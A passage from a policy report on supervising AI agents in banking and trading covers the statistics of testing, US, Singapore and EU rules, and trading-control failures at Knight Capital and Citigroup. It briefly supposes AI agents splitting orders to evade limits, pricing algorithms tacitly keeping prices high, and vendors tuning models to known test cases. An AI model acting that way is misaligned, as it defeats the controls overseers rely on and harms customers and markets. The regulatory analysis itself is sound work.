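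This works for gradual change in a measure the bank has chosen to follow. It helps less when a vendor replaces the agent's language model, because the total amount moved could stay the same while the agent starts treating a particular group of customers differently. FINMA's Guidance 08/2024, which does cover generative AI, has the same gap because it leaves firms to choose what to measure.

### How much testing can prove

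Whichever document applies, a bank has to decide how many tests are enough. Suppose each decision by its savings agent has the same small chance p of being seriously wrong. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and the bank runs 3,000 tests, that chance is about 5%. So a bank that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, if all n tests pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

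| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at 20,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

An agent could pass all 3,000 tests and still cause 20 customers a day to lose money. The true failure rate could be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

The tests must also cover realistic conditions, including falling interest rates, and be independent of each other. If the bank takes 100 customer situations and has a language model reword each one 30 times, it has 3,000 tests but not much more evidence than 100 tests would give. Even if 100 tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or 600 failures a day.

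After launch, the bank can check a sample of real decisions. If 20 of each day's 20,000 decisions are wrong and staff review 200 a day, they will find one wrong decision every five days on average. About 100 will have occurred by then. Staff will need 15 days to be 95% sure of finding at least one, by which time about 300 will have occurred.

The bank has to test the agent again after each update, because the old results apply only if the new version behaves like the old one, and the bank doesn't yet know whether it does. Suppose the agent changes every week and staff review 1,400 decisions per version. Even if all are correct, the bank can rule out only failure rates above about 0.2%, or 43 failures a day. Even after years of reviews without finding a mistake, it will know no more than that about the version in use.

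Banks can do better by keeping their test cases and running each new version on them before launch. A computer can run 3,000 cases quickly, and nobody has to judge them again if the correct answers are already on file. But repeated testing makes it more likely that a flawed version will pass by luck. A version with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and if developers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A vendor that has seen the cases may also tune its model to them. Some of the cases therefore have to be new each time, and somebody has to work out their correct answers.

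Staff can also focus on transfers where mistakes are likely. Suppose the bank flags every transfer that triggers a penalty or involves a customer who recently moved money. These make up 2% of the total, or 400 a day, and include 16 of the 20 daily mistakes. Reviewing 200 of them a day finds eight mistakes on average, while a random sample of the same size finds one every five days. But flags only help with mistakes that somebody has thought of. To catch behaviour that nobody foresaw, the bank still has to review some transfers at random, which is slow for the reasons above.

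None of these methods reveals rare failures quickly. The EU's conformity assessment, which certain AI systems must pass before they go on the market, has the same statistical problem, as does any other approval based on testing. A bank that cannot show that an agent fails less than 20 times a day can still limit the loss from each failure. If the agent can transfer no more than £500 at a time, and cannot make a second transfer to the same place within a week, 20 failures a day put at most £10,000 a day at risk.

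### What US examiners now ask about

US supervisors have begun to fill the gap by asking about AI in routine bank examinations, starting in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). By October the Federal Reserve and two other top regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). This matters for banks with less than $30 billion in assets, which the federal guidance mostly leaves out.

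The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the fullest document, a framework for examiners issued on 4 November. The title uses the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The framework's 16 components cover matters such as permitted use, human oversight, testing and vendors. The OCC (2026) intends it mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The agency expects to update the framework regularly and says that AI helped to prepare it.

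The OCC's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This test is better than the one in the April guidance, which excludes the simple agent because it is not complex. It also accounts for new permissions, which model validation would miss.

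Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's components. Before launch and again after any material change, a bank may write down what an agent is for, which data and systems it may use, and when a person should review or suspend it. Oversight can mean that a person approves each action, or that a person watches and can step in. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could do serious harm, which are difficult to monitor because they seldom appear in a sample. How often and how independently the bank validates the system may depend on how fast it changes and whether a vendor updates it continuously.

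The framework's usual verb is "may", and, as Morrison Foerster points out, it creates no expectations for banks. It doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how quickly someone must be able to suspend an agent. But banks now know what their examiners have been told to think about, and many will prepare answers to all 16 components. SR 11-7 became close to compulsory in much the same way. This time, however, the agencies promised in April not to criticise a bank merely for departing from their guidance, and an examiner who treats the November framework as a checklist would be going against the spirit of that promise.

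### Singapore and the international bodies

By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed AI risk management guidelines in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents as well as older kinds of AI. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions. Each institution would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Reliance is the most relevant of these for agents, since it rises as people stop checking what the system does. The proposal included a 12-month transition period.

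These are still guidelines, and inventory entries can go out of date in Singapore as easily as in Switzerland. But a Singaporean bank would not have to decide whether a savings agent is generative, agentic or statistical to know which guidance applies. The authority covers all of them in one framework and varies the strictness by risk. The OCC takes a similar approach in its November document, but did not in April.

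Recommendations from international bodies bind banks only if national authorities adopt them. In 2021 IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, advised that firms using AI should test their algorithms before deployment and monitor them afterwards, and in 2026 it added a toolkit for supervisors. In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, named reliance on a few suppliers and the tendency of similar models to act alike among the main dangers of AI. It opened a consultation on AI in June 2026.

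More testing by each bank would not remove either danger. Ten banks could each test agents built on the same vendor's model 3,000 times without a failure, and all 30,000 tests could still have missed the conditions in which all ten agents fail together.

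## Fixed limits on automated trading

Software was choosing the timing, price and size of orders long before banks had AI agents. The rules for trading software are the longest-running example in finance of detailed requirements for software that acts on its own. They require firms to test trading algorithms and also to put hard limits on the orders those algorithms send. Accidents in 2010, 2012 and 2022 give some idea of how well these requirements work.

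### The controls, step by step

The main US rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, including one that lets customers trade through its connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). Brokers had to comply from July 2011.

The EU's counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade with algorithms. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the FCA still checks firms against it. The FCA and the PRA also have their own short rules on algorithmic trading. The FCA has proposed moving the inherited EU companion rules for exchanges into its Handbook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure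 developments*.

| Control | EU Regulation 2017/589 | US Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | Articles 5 to 7, with stress tests under Article 10 | No list of tests, but paragraph (b) requires adequate controls overall |
| Price and size limits on orders | Article 15 | Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) |
| Limits on total exposure | Article 15 before trades, Article 17 after them | Paragraph (c)(1)(i) |
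| Live monitoring | Article 16 | Paragraph (c)(2), immediate trade reports to surveillance staff |
| Stop control | Article 12 | Not named |
| Yearly review | Article 9 | Paragraph (e), with a certificate from the chief executive |

Suppose a fund asks a broker to sell a million shares, and the broker's algorithm breaks this into thousands of small orders over a day. Under the EU rules, the controls work like this:

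1. Before the algorithm goes live, the broker tests it in a simulated market and checks that it works with the exchange's systems. The broker's own trading systems must be able to cope with twice their busiest traffic of the past six months.
2. Before each order leaves, software compares it with fixed limits. There is a price collar, which blocks orders too far from the current price, as well as a maximum value, a maximum number of shares and a maximum number of messages. A throttle stops an algorithm from repeating the same action too often.
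3. While the algorithm trades, staff watch it and receive alerts about breached limits or signs of disorder.
4. If something goes wrong, the broker must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange. It cannot cancel trades that have already happened.
5. If prices move too fast, the exchange can pause trading for everyone. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), exchanges need mechanisms to manage volatility, and must require their members to have stop controls.

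These rules handle a mistake split into many small orders better than a simple cap on the size of each order does. The US rule also covers orders that are too large over a short period or that look like duplicates. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, expects firms to check the original order, each smaller order it is split into, and the running total.

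### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 a fund manager set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The manager used an algorithm that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

An algorithm with this instruction sells faster as the market gets busier. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If other algorithms then start passing contracts back and forth and volume rises to 30,000, it sells 2,700, even if nobody new wants to buy. Between 2.32 and 2.45 that afternoon, it sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, buyers' outstanding orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Markets that were already down fell more than 5% further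 within minutes and then rebounded rapidly, as the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describe. (The CFTC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, oversees US futures markets.)

The SEC did not adopt the Market Access Rule until six months later, and the rule probably would not have helped. It covers securities, not futures, and the fund manager meant to sell all of those contracts. A price collar might not have stopped the algorithm either, because collars are usually set around the current price and move down with it. A fixed minimum price would have stopped the selling, but nobody had required one.

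### Whether trading halts reduce the damage

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buying interest increased and the price began to recover. The pause seems to have helped even though nobody had yet worked out the cause and the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2.51.

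A different kind of pause did not help some individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in companies such as Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but orders moved to other exchanges that stayed open and may have had fewer buyers. Accenture shares traded at one cent while the E-mini was already recovering. This comparison comes from CME Group, which has an interest in the conclusion because it owns the exchange where the pause worked. Still, it makes sense that a halt on only one of many exchanges can push orders to worse prices.

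US share trading now normally stops on all exchanges for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of them the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The bad news was real and prices might have fallen further without the halts, so those closes do not show that the halts failed. A halt probably helps most when the price is wrong and buyers need a moment to notice. It may also do some harm beforehand, since traders who expect a halt at 7% have a reason to sell at 6%.

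The evidence on trading halts is mixed, and it comes mostly from a few dramatic days, for which nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt. It is also unclear how a halt would work for savings agents that move deposits. Investors accept that a stock exchange may close for 15 minutes, but customers who hear that their bank has paused withdrawals may conclude that it has run out of money.

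### Knight Capital

The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight was adding code to its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When orders arrived with the setting switched on, that server ran Power Peg. Power Peg used to count the shares it traded and stop when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting, so the server kept sending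 orders.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error called "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

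The rule was already in force, but Knight had not built the controls it required. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but did not adequately check the orders the router sent out. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000.

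Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied with the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed the annual certificate, which, because of a drafting error, said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

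### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The only figure the trader checked showed minus 58 million, because a data feed was down and the system had set the price of a unit to −1.

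A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once without reading the full list. Another box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened to the order.

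| What happened | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single stocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected part of it because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part of it during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

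The rule was in place, and automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The damage would have been far worse if the algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the whole day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 14 minutes.

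Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important control, a hard limit on the total value of such an order. The New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk did have a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock, but this would in theory allow an order of almost $700 billion across 349 stocks. Another control suspended a stock if its price moved too far from where it was when the order arrived. Staff had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident.

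Human monitoring had almost no effect. One team, which normally watched clients' orders and was covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the PRA. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that the regulator had criticised Citigroup's trading controls repeatedly since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to Citigroup and other firms specifically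 about automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup had fixed many of the problems its own auditors found, but it did not install the missing $4 billion limit in London until 13 May 2022, 11 days after the accident.

Neither authority based its fine on Article 15 of Regulation 2017/589, the detailed rule on price and size limits. Although automated trading is among the most rule-based areas of financial supervision, both relied on their general principles and on short rules requiring effective controls that suit the firm's business. One possible reason is that Citigroup did have a maximum order value, as Article 15 requires, but had set it at $2 billion, which was far too high to be useful.

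### Why limits work without understanding the agent

New York's $4 billion limit was 69 times what the London trader meant to sell, so it would rarely have stopped an ordinary order. The mistaken order was 111 times the limit, so the limit would have cancelled all of it. It would have done so without anyone foreseeing that a trader might type in the wrong box, and it would have worked equally well against leftover code like Knight's or a strategy that an AI agent had learned by itself.

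The main advantage of hard limits over testing and explanation is that they work without anyone understanding the agent. A reviewer who tries to establish why an agent acts as it does has to start again after every update, and may still be wrong. A limit on total orders only requires adding them up, and it bounds the loss even if the agent behaves in a way nobody has seen before.

But limits are implemented in software, which can fail. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it, and a bug caused this change to disable the control that blocked duplicate orders as well. Four months later, a single client order set off about 600 orders a second, and the router generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The staff monitoring the algorithm did not notice the problem because the disabled control could not alert them.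 Citigroup had also tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them.

Missing data can disable a limit too. The London desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of an order, but on the day of the accident the system displayed a warning that it could not find the total. The trader would have had to scroll to the end of the list to read that warning. A control that cannot calculate an order's total value should block the order until somebody can.

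### Where limits stop working

Firms usually choose their own limits. The US rule requires "appropriate" thresholds, and ESMA says firms can set their hard blocks at their own discretion, based on their risk appetite and the markets they trade in. This makes sense because a limit that suits a large bank would be too high to protect a small broker. It also means that these codified rules depend on a principle, so an examiner can see at once whether a limit exists but needs judgement to decide whether it is low enough.

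Limits also tend to loosen over time. At Citigroup, traders in equity derivatives changed one limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's policy required, and 31 of those changes raised it. ESMA expects the risk and compliance departments to be involved in any change to a hard block, and says traders should not be able to get around one by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. An AI agent could learn to split orders this way by trial and error, as with loans split to avoid a threshold, so the limit on the running total matters more for agents than for people.

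Even a good limit on total trading covers only one firm. The algorithm in the Flash Crash did what its user wanted, and the price collapsed because of how other traders' algorithms responded. If a hundred funds each sold within their limits on the same afternoon, the price could still collapse. Of the controls listed, only trading halts apply to all firms together, and they begin after the price has moved.

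Limits on price and quantity don't prevent every harm. A trader can place modest orders, intending to cancel them, to give others a false impression of demand. Each order complies with Article 15, so Article 13 separately requires firms to run automated surveillance for manipulation, and people have to judge the alerts. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without an agreement would also stay within every limit. A cap on a savings agent's transfers would reduce the losses from a bad transfer but would not show whether the transfer suited the customer.

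### Algorithms that retrain

Supervisors have recently begun to address trading software that changes after approval. ESMA's non-binding briefing followed a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls, prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic markets. It recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or introducing new markets, data feeds or stop controls. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, a problem the PRA also raised about models that adjust themselves. When a vendor runs the algorithm, the firm must be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent.

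The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at 10 firms that trade with their own money. All 10 had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. However, some firms tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios, had not written down what counted as a material change, or had compliance staff who did not know enough to challenge the traders. Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulations. The FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal confirmations that they would make progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). Firms did best on the controls that are easiest to specify in advance and worse on those that depend on judgement. This pattern is plausible, though 10 specialist firms are a small sample.

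Those weaknesses matter more if the software changes often. A firm that retrains a trading agent every week and treats each retraining as a material change has to test it 52 times a year against a wide range of market conditions. Its hard limits keep working between tests, whichever version is running. But someone still has to check that the limits suit what the agent now does, and Citigroup did not check one of its limits for more than two years.

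## How the EU AI Act treats credit and insurance systems

The EU's trading rules limit what a firm's software can do on an exchange. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers every industry, works more like EU safety law for toys and lifts, in that the provider has to assess certain AI systems against a set of requirements before anyone uses them. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

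### Which uses are high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and essential services. The two financial uses on the list are judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance.

A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider gives in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. It does not depend on how autonomous the system is. A bank cannot take a credit-scoring system out of the category by having an employee approve every loan, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These non-binding guidelines, which the Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026, put the boundaries roughly here:

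| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Scoring people for mortgages and ordinary consumer loans | Scoring companies, or scoring people only for travel loans, premium credit cards or loans to buy securities |
| Setting a loan's interest rate in the same system that scores the borrower | Setting the rate in a separate system, even one that uses the score |
| Deciding whom to cover with life or health insurance, and at what price | Pricing car or home insurance, or handling health insurance claims |
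| Detecting fraud as a feature of a system that prices life insurance | Detecting fraud in credit applications |

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading or moving customers' savings, so other financial law has to cover agents that do only these things. But a savings agent would become high-risk if the bank let it decide who gets an overdraft.

Most firms can tell quickly from the list whether the Act's main duties apply to them, but the list leaves out some uses that can do similar harm. A fraud detector that checks 200,000 loan applications a year, flags 2% of them and is wrong about a quarter of those would flag 1,000 honest applicants a year, some of whom would lose the loan. The Commission's draft keeps such a detector outside the category even if the bank uses its output to assess creditworthiness.

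A provider can also claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents. This rarely helps lenders, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and credit scoring nearly always does. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't help either. If one agent reads payslips, another estimates spending and a third recommends a decision, the Commission would treat them as a single system. This approach is sensible because agents can behave differently together than they do alone.

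### The duties before launch

Suppose a bank builds a lending agent on a vendor's language model. As the provider, it has six main duties:

1. Risk management: the bank identifies foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, such as discrimination against some borrowers, and reduces them. It repeats this throughout the agent's life.
2. Data: the bank uses relevant and sufficiently representative data and checks the data for bias. It may exceptionally use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to find bias.
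3. Documentation: the bank records the agent's design, purpose, tests and limits.
4. Logging: the agent automatically records events, so that somebody can later trace what happened.
5. Human oversight: staff must be able to understand the agent's limits, override its decisions and stop it.
6. Accuracy: the agent must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and the bank states its level of accuracy in the instructions.

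The bank then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks that the agent meets the requirements. For credit and insurance systems, the provider does this itself, with no outside examination required. It then signs a declaration that the system complies, adds the EU's CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. A bank that tested its agent badly could therefore still declare that it complies. As a deployer, the bank must also assess how the agent could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, then monitor it and keep its logs.

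The Act specifies which uses it covers and what steps providers must take, but terms such as "appropriate" accuracy leave open how strict providers must be. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. Providers that follow the official standards will be legally presumed to comply, much as the FCA treats a firm that follows its Handbook guidance as compliant. Without the standards, a bank has to decide for itself, for example, whether wrongly refusing 5% of good borrowers is acceptable.

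### How the duties fit into banking law

The Act lets banks meet some of these duties through their existing procedures. It treats a bank that follows EU internal governance rules as having most of the required quality management system, though the bank still needs AI risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting. The bank can keep the agent's documents and logs with its other regulatory records.

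National financial supervisors normally enforce the Act for banks. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave the Commission's AI Office more power but left financial institutions' high-risk systems under these supervisors. But if a technology company sold a lending agent built on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise that company, while a national supervisor would oversee the bank using the agent. The two authorities would have to cooperate to find out whether the model or the bank had caused a bad decision.

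The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates EU bank supervision, compared the Act with banking and payments law and published its conclusions on 21 November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. It planned to spend 2026 and 2027 promoting a common approach among supervisors. The EBA concentrated on credit scoring and found that the Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complemented existing ones, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*.

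This helps avoid duplicate paperwork, but the two sets of requirements protect different people. Banking law largely addresses the risk that a bank will lose money. A lending agent could accurately predict total losses while refusing too many good borrowers from one ethnic group. Those refusals would harm the borrowers without endangering the bank's capital.

Some large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that calculates capital and also scores individual borrowers is high-risk. If the bank has two separate systems, only the scoring system is high-risk. But EU capital rules expect banks to use the same ratings for lending decisions as for calculating capital, and the Commission wants firms and supervisors to decide case by case whether a bank has one system or two. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines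 on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes the difficulty of applying the Act alongside existing requirements for bank models.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), this is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) emphasises that the modified system is legally a new system.

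When a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider settled in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications under the Act. For example, a bank could document that its lending agent will retrain every month on new repayment records, use the same 40 inputs, and wrongly refuse no more than 6% of good borrowers overall and 7% in any age group. A version that wrongly refused 5% of good borrowers overall and 6% of those under 25 would be within the plan, but one that wrongly refused 8% of those under 25 would not.

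This is a good way to handle changes to the agent, because the bank must say in advance how large they may be. But the bank both writes the plan and judges whether the agent has kept to it. With a 15% limit, the bank would rarely need a new assessment, unless a supervisor objected that such an agent was not accurate enough to begin with.

Three kinds of change show how the definition works for agents.

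A vendor may replace the language model in a bank's system. *Update Opacity* (2026) concludes that an unplanned change needs a new assessment if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. To find out whether the new model affects compliance, the bank has to rerun its tests for accuracy and bias, which are already a large part of an assessment.

It is unclear whether a bank can plan for an update without knowing what it will contain. The bank could document that it will accept any new version that passes a fixed set of tests, but it would then have foreseen the update without foreseeing its effects. The allowance for learning systems may not help either, because replacing a model may not count as learning. If regulators accept test-based plans, a bank could adopt a very different model without a new assessment. If they reject them, a bank whose vendor updates its model monthly might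 need 12 assessments a year.

The bank also needs to know when the vendor changes the model. The Act requires a written agreement under which the supplier provides the information and technical access the bank needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. That should give banks a stronger argument for advance notice of updates, although the text does not explicitly mention notice.

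A bank may need a new assessment under the Act when it gives its credit agent a new tool. A currency converter probably wouldn't require one. A tool that lets the agent read applicants' bank transactions probably would, unless the bank had planned for it, because it gives the agent new data and possibly new sources of bias. If the agent used to recommend loans to an employee and can now pay them out itself, the change affects human oversight and perhaps the intended purpose too. The language model could be the same in all three cases, so the Act covers some changes in permissions that a review of the model alone would miss.

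If a bank buys the whole agent from a vendor, the vendor is the provider, but the bank takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the agent. The bank therefore has a reason to make its changes look small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that firms may adjust a system's written instructions instead of retraining its model and argue that the change is not substantial, even if the effect is the same. Black's example of a firm that combined orders to escape a threshold is similar. The definition of substantial modification refers to effects on compliance, not to technical methods, so a supervisor that noticed the change could answer this argument well.

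The third is learning in use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* counts behaviour as part of the original design if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it, whereas unplanned learning may need a new assessment. Monthly retraining under the bank's plan therefore needs no new assessment. But an agent can also learn by keeping notes. Suppose that after 5,000 applications it has noted that seasonal workers often miss payments, and it starts refusing nearly all of them, though nobody has edited the agent or its model. Whether the system has changed depends on whether the notes are part of it or only data that it uses.

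*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider must define which parts of a running agent belong to the system before it can measure substantial modification. A bank could do this by listing the model, instructions, tools and memory in its documentation and saving a copy of each at launch. The Act does not clearly require such a list.

The definition is also unclear about small changes that add up, a problem that the PRA and ESMA have raised about bank models and trading algorithms. Here too, the safest reading is to compare each version with the one the bank assessed. If the economy worsens and an unchanged agent becomes less accurate, the test for a substantial modification does not apply, because the system itself has not changed.

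The Act calls for Commission guidelines on substantial modification, and the Commission was also preparing guidelines on who becomes responsible when a firm alters someone else's system. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification address agents mainly by treating linked actions as one system. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for what outside assessors are qualified to examine, but lenders and insurers don't need an outside assessor.

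### Monitoring after launch

Post-market monitoring is the Act's main protection against changes that nobody made deliberately. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still complies. The bank could catch the agent's treatment of seasonal workers by comparing refusal rates across occupations each month. It would then have to correct the agent, whether or not the notes counted as part of the system.

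Under the Act, the provider chooses what to measure. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's documentation requirements into questions for providers of hiring systems, which are also high-risk, including how they separate relevant changes from minor ones and how their monitoring results lead to corrections. A lender would have to answer the same questions, and two lenders could reasonably give different answers.

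*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticises the Act for treating compliance as a lasting property of a system. A provider does not have to state how confident it is that the system complies, how long the claim holds or how many failures are tolerable. The paper proposes giving each claim a confidence level and an end date, and treating any change to a system's configuration as substantial. The criticism fits credit systems well, because the provider's own declaration has no expiry date. Certificates from outside assessors, which other kinds of systems may need, expire after four or five years at most. Treating every change as substantial would be clearer than the present test, but a lender might leave a known fault in place to avoid another assessment.

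### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk credit and insurance systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were behind schedule. The Commission's draft classification guidelines had also missed their deadline of 2 February 2026 by more than three months.

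There is a good case for the delay. Without standards, each bank would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and might have paid to redo the work once the standards arrived. Countries without a working authority could not have enforced the duties consistently. In the meantime, borrowers keep some protection under banking and data protection law, and under new EU consumer credit rules that started to apply in November 2026 and let them ask for a person to review an automated credit assessment.

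The case against the delay is that borrowers and insurance customers get the Act's protections 16 months later than promised, while lenders continue to adopt AI. A delay also rewards the organisations that were late and gives firms a reason to expect another one. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the readiness of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates let banks plan, but the standards may still not be ready in time. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, for example, is due on 2 September 2027, which leaves firms three months to use it.

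The delay is stronger evidence that detailed requirements are slow to write than that they go out of date. A duty to be appropriately accurate applies equally to a language model and an older scoring formula, but firms lacked the detail they needed to test whether a system met it. UK and US supervisors had not solved this problem either, since the material they published on AI agents in the autumn of 2026 was non-binding and contained few numbers.

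The change of date also affects which systems the Act covers. A high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Act's introductory text treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. For credit scoring, the Commission's draft also points to the definition of a "material change" in the rules on bank capital models. That definition depends partly on how much a change lowers the bank's capital requirements, which may hardly change when an agent starts refusing a small group of borrowers.

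A simple scoring formula that a bank launches in November 2027 and never changes could stay exempt for years. A lending agent launched the same day would probably lose its exemption sooner, because its vendor is likely to replace the model. The systems that change most therefore come under the Act first, but banks also have a reason to delay replacing an old model, even if the new one treats borrowers more fairly.

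## One faulty credit agent under four regimes

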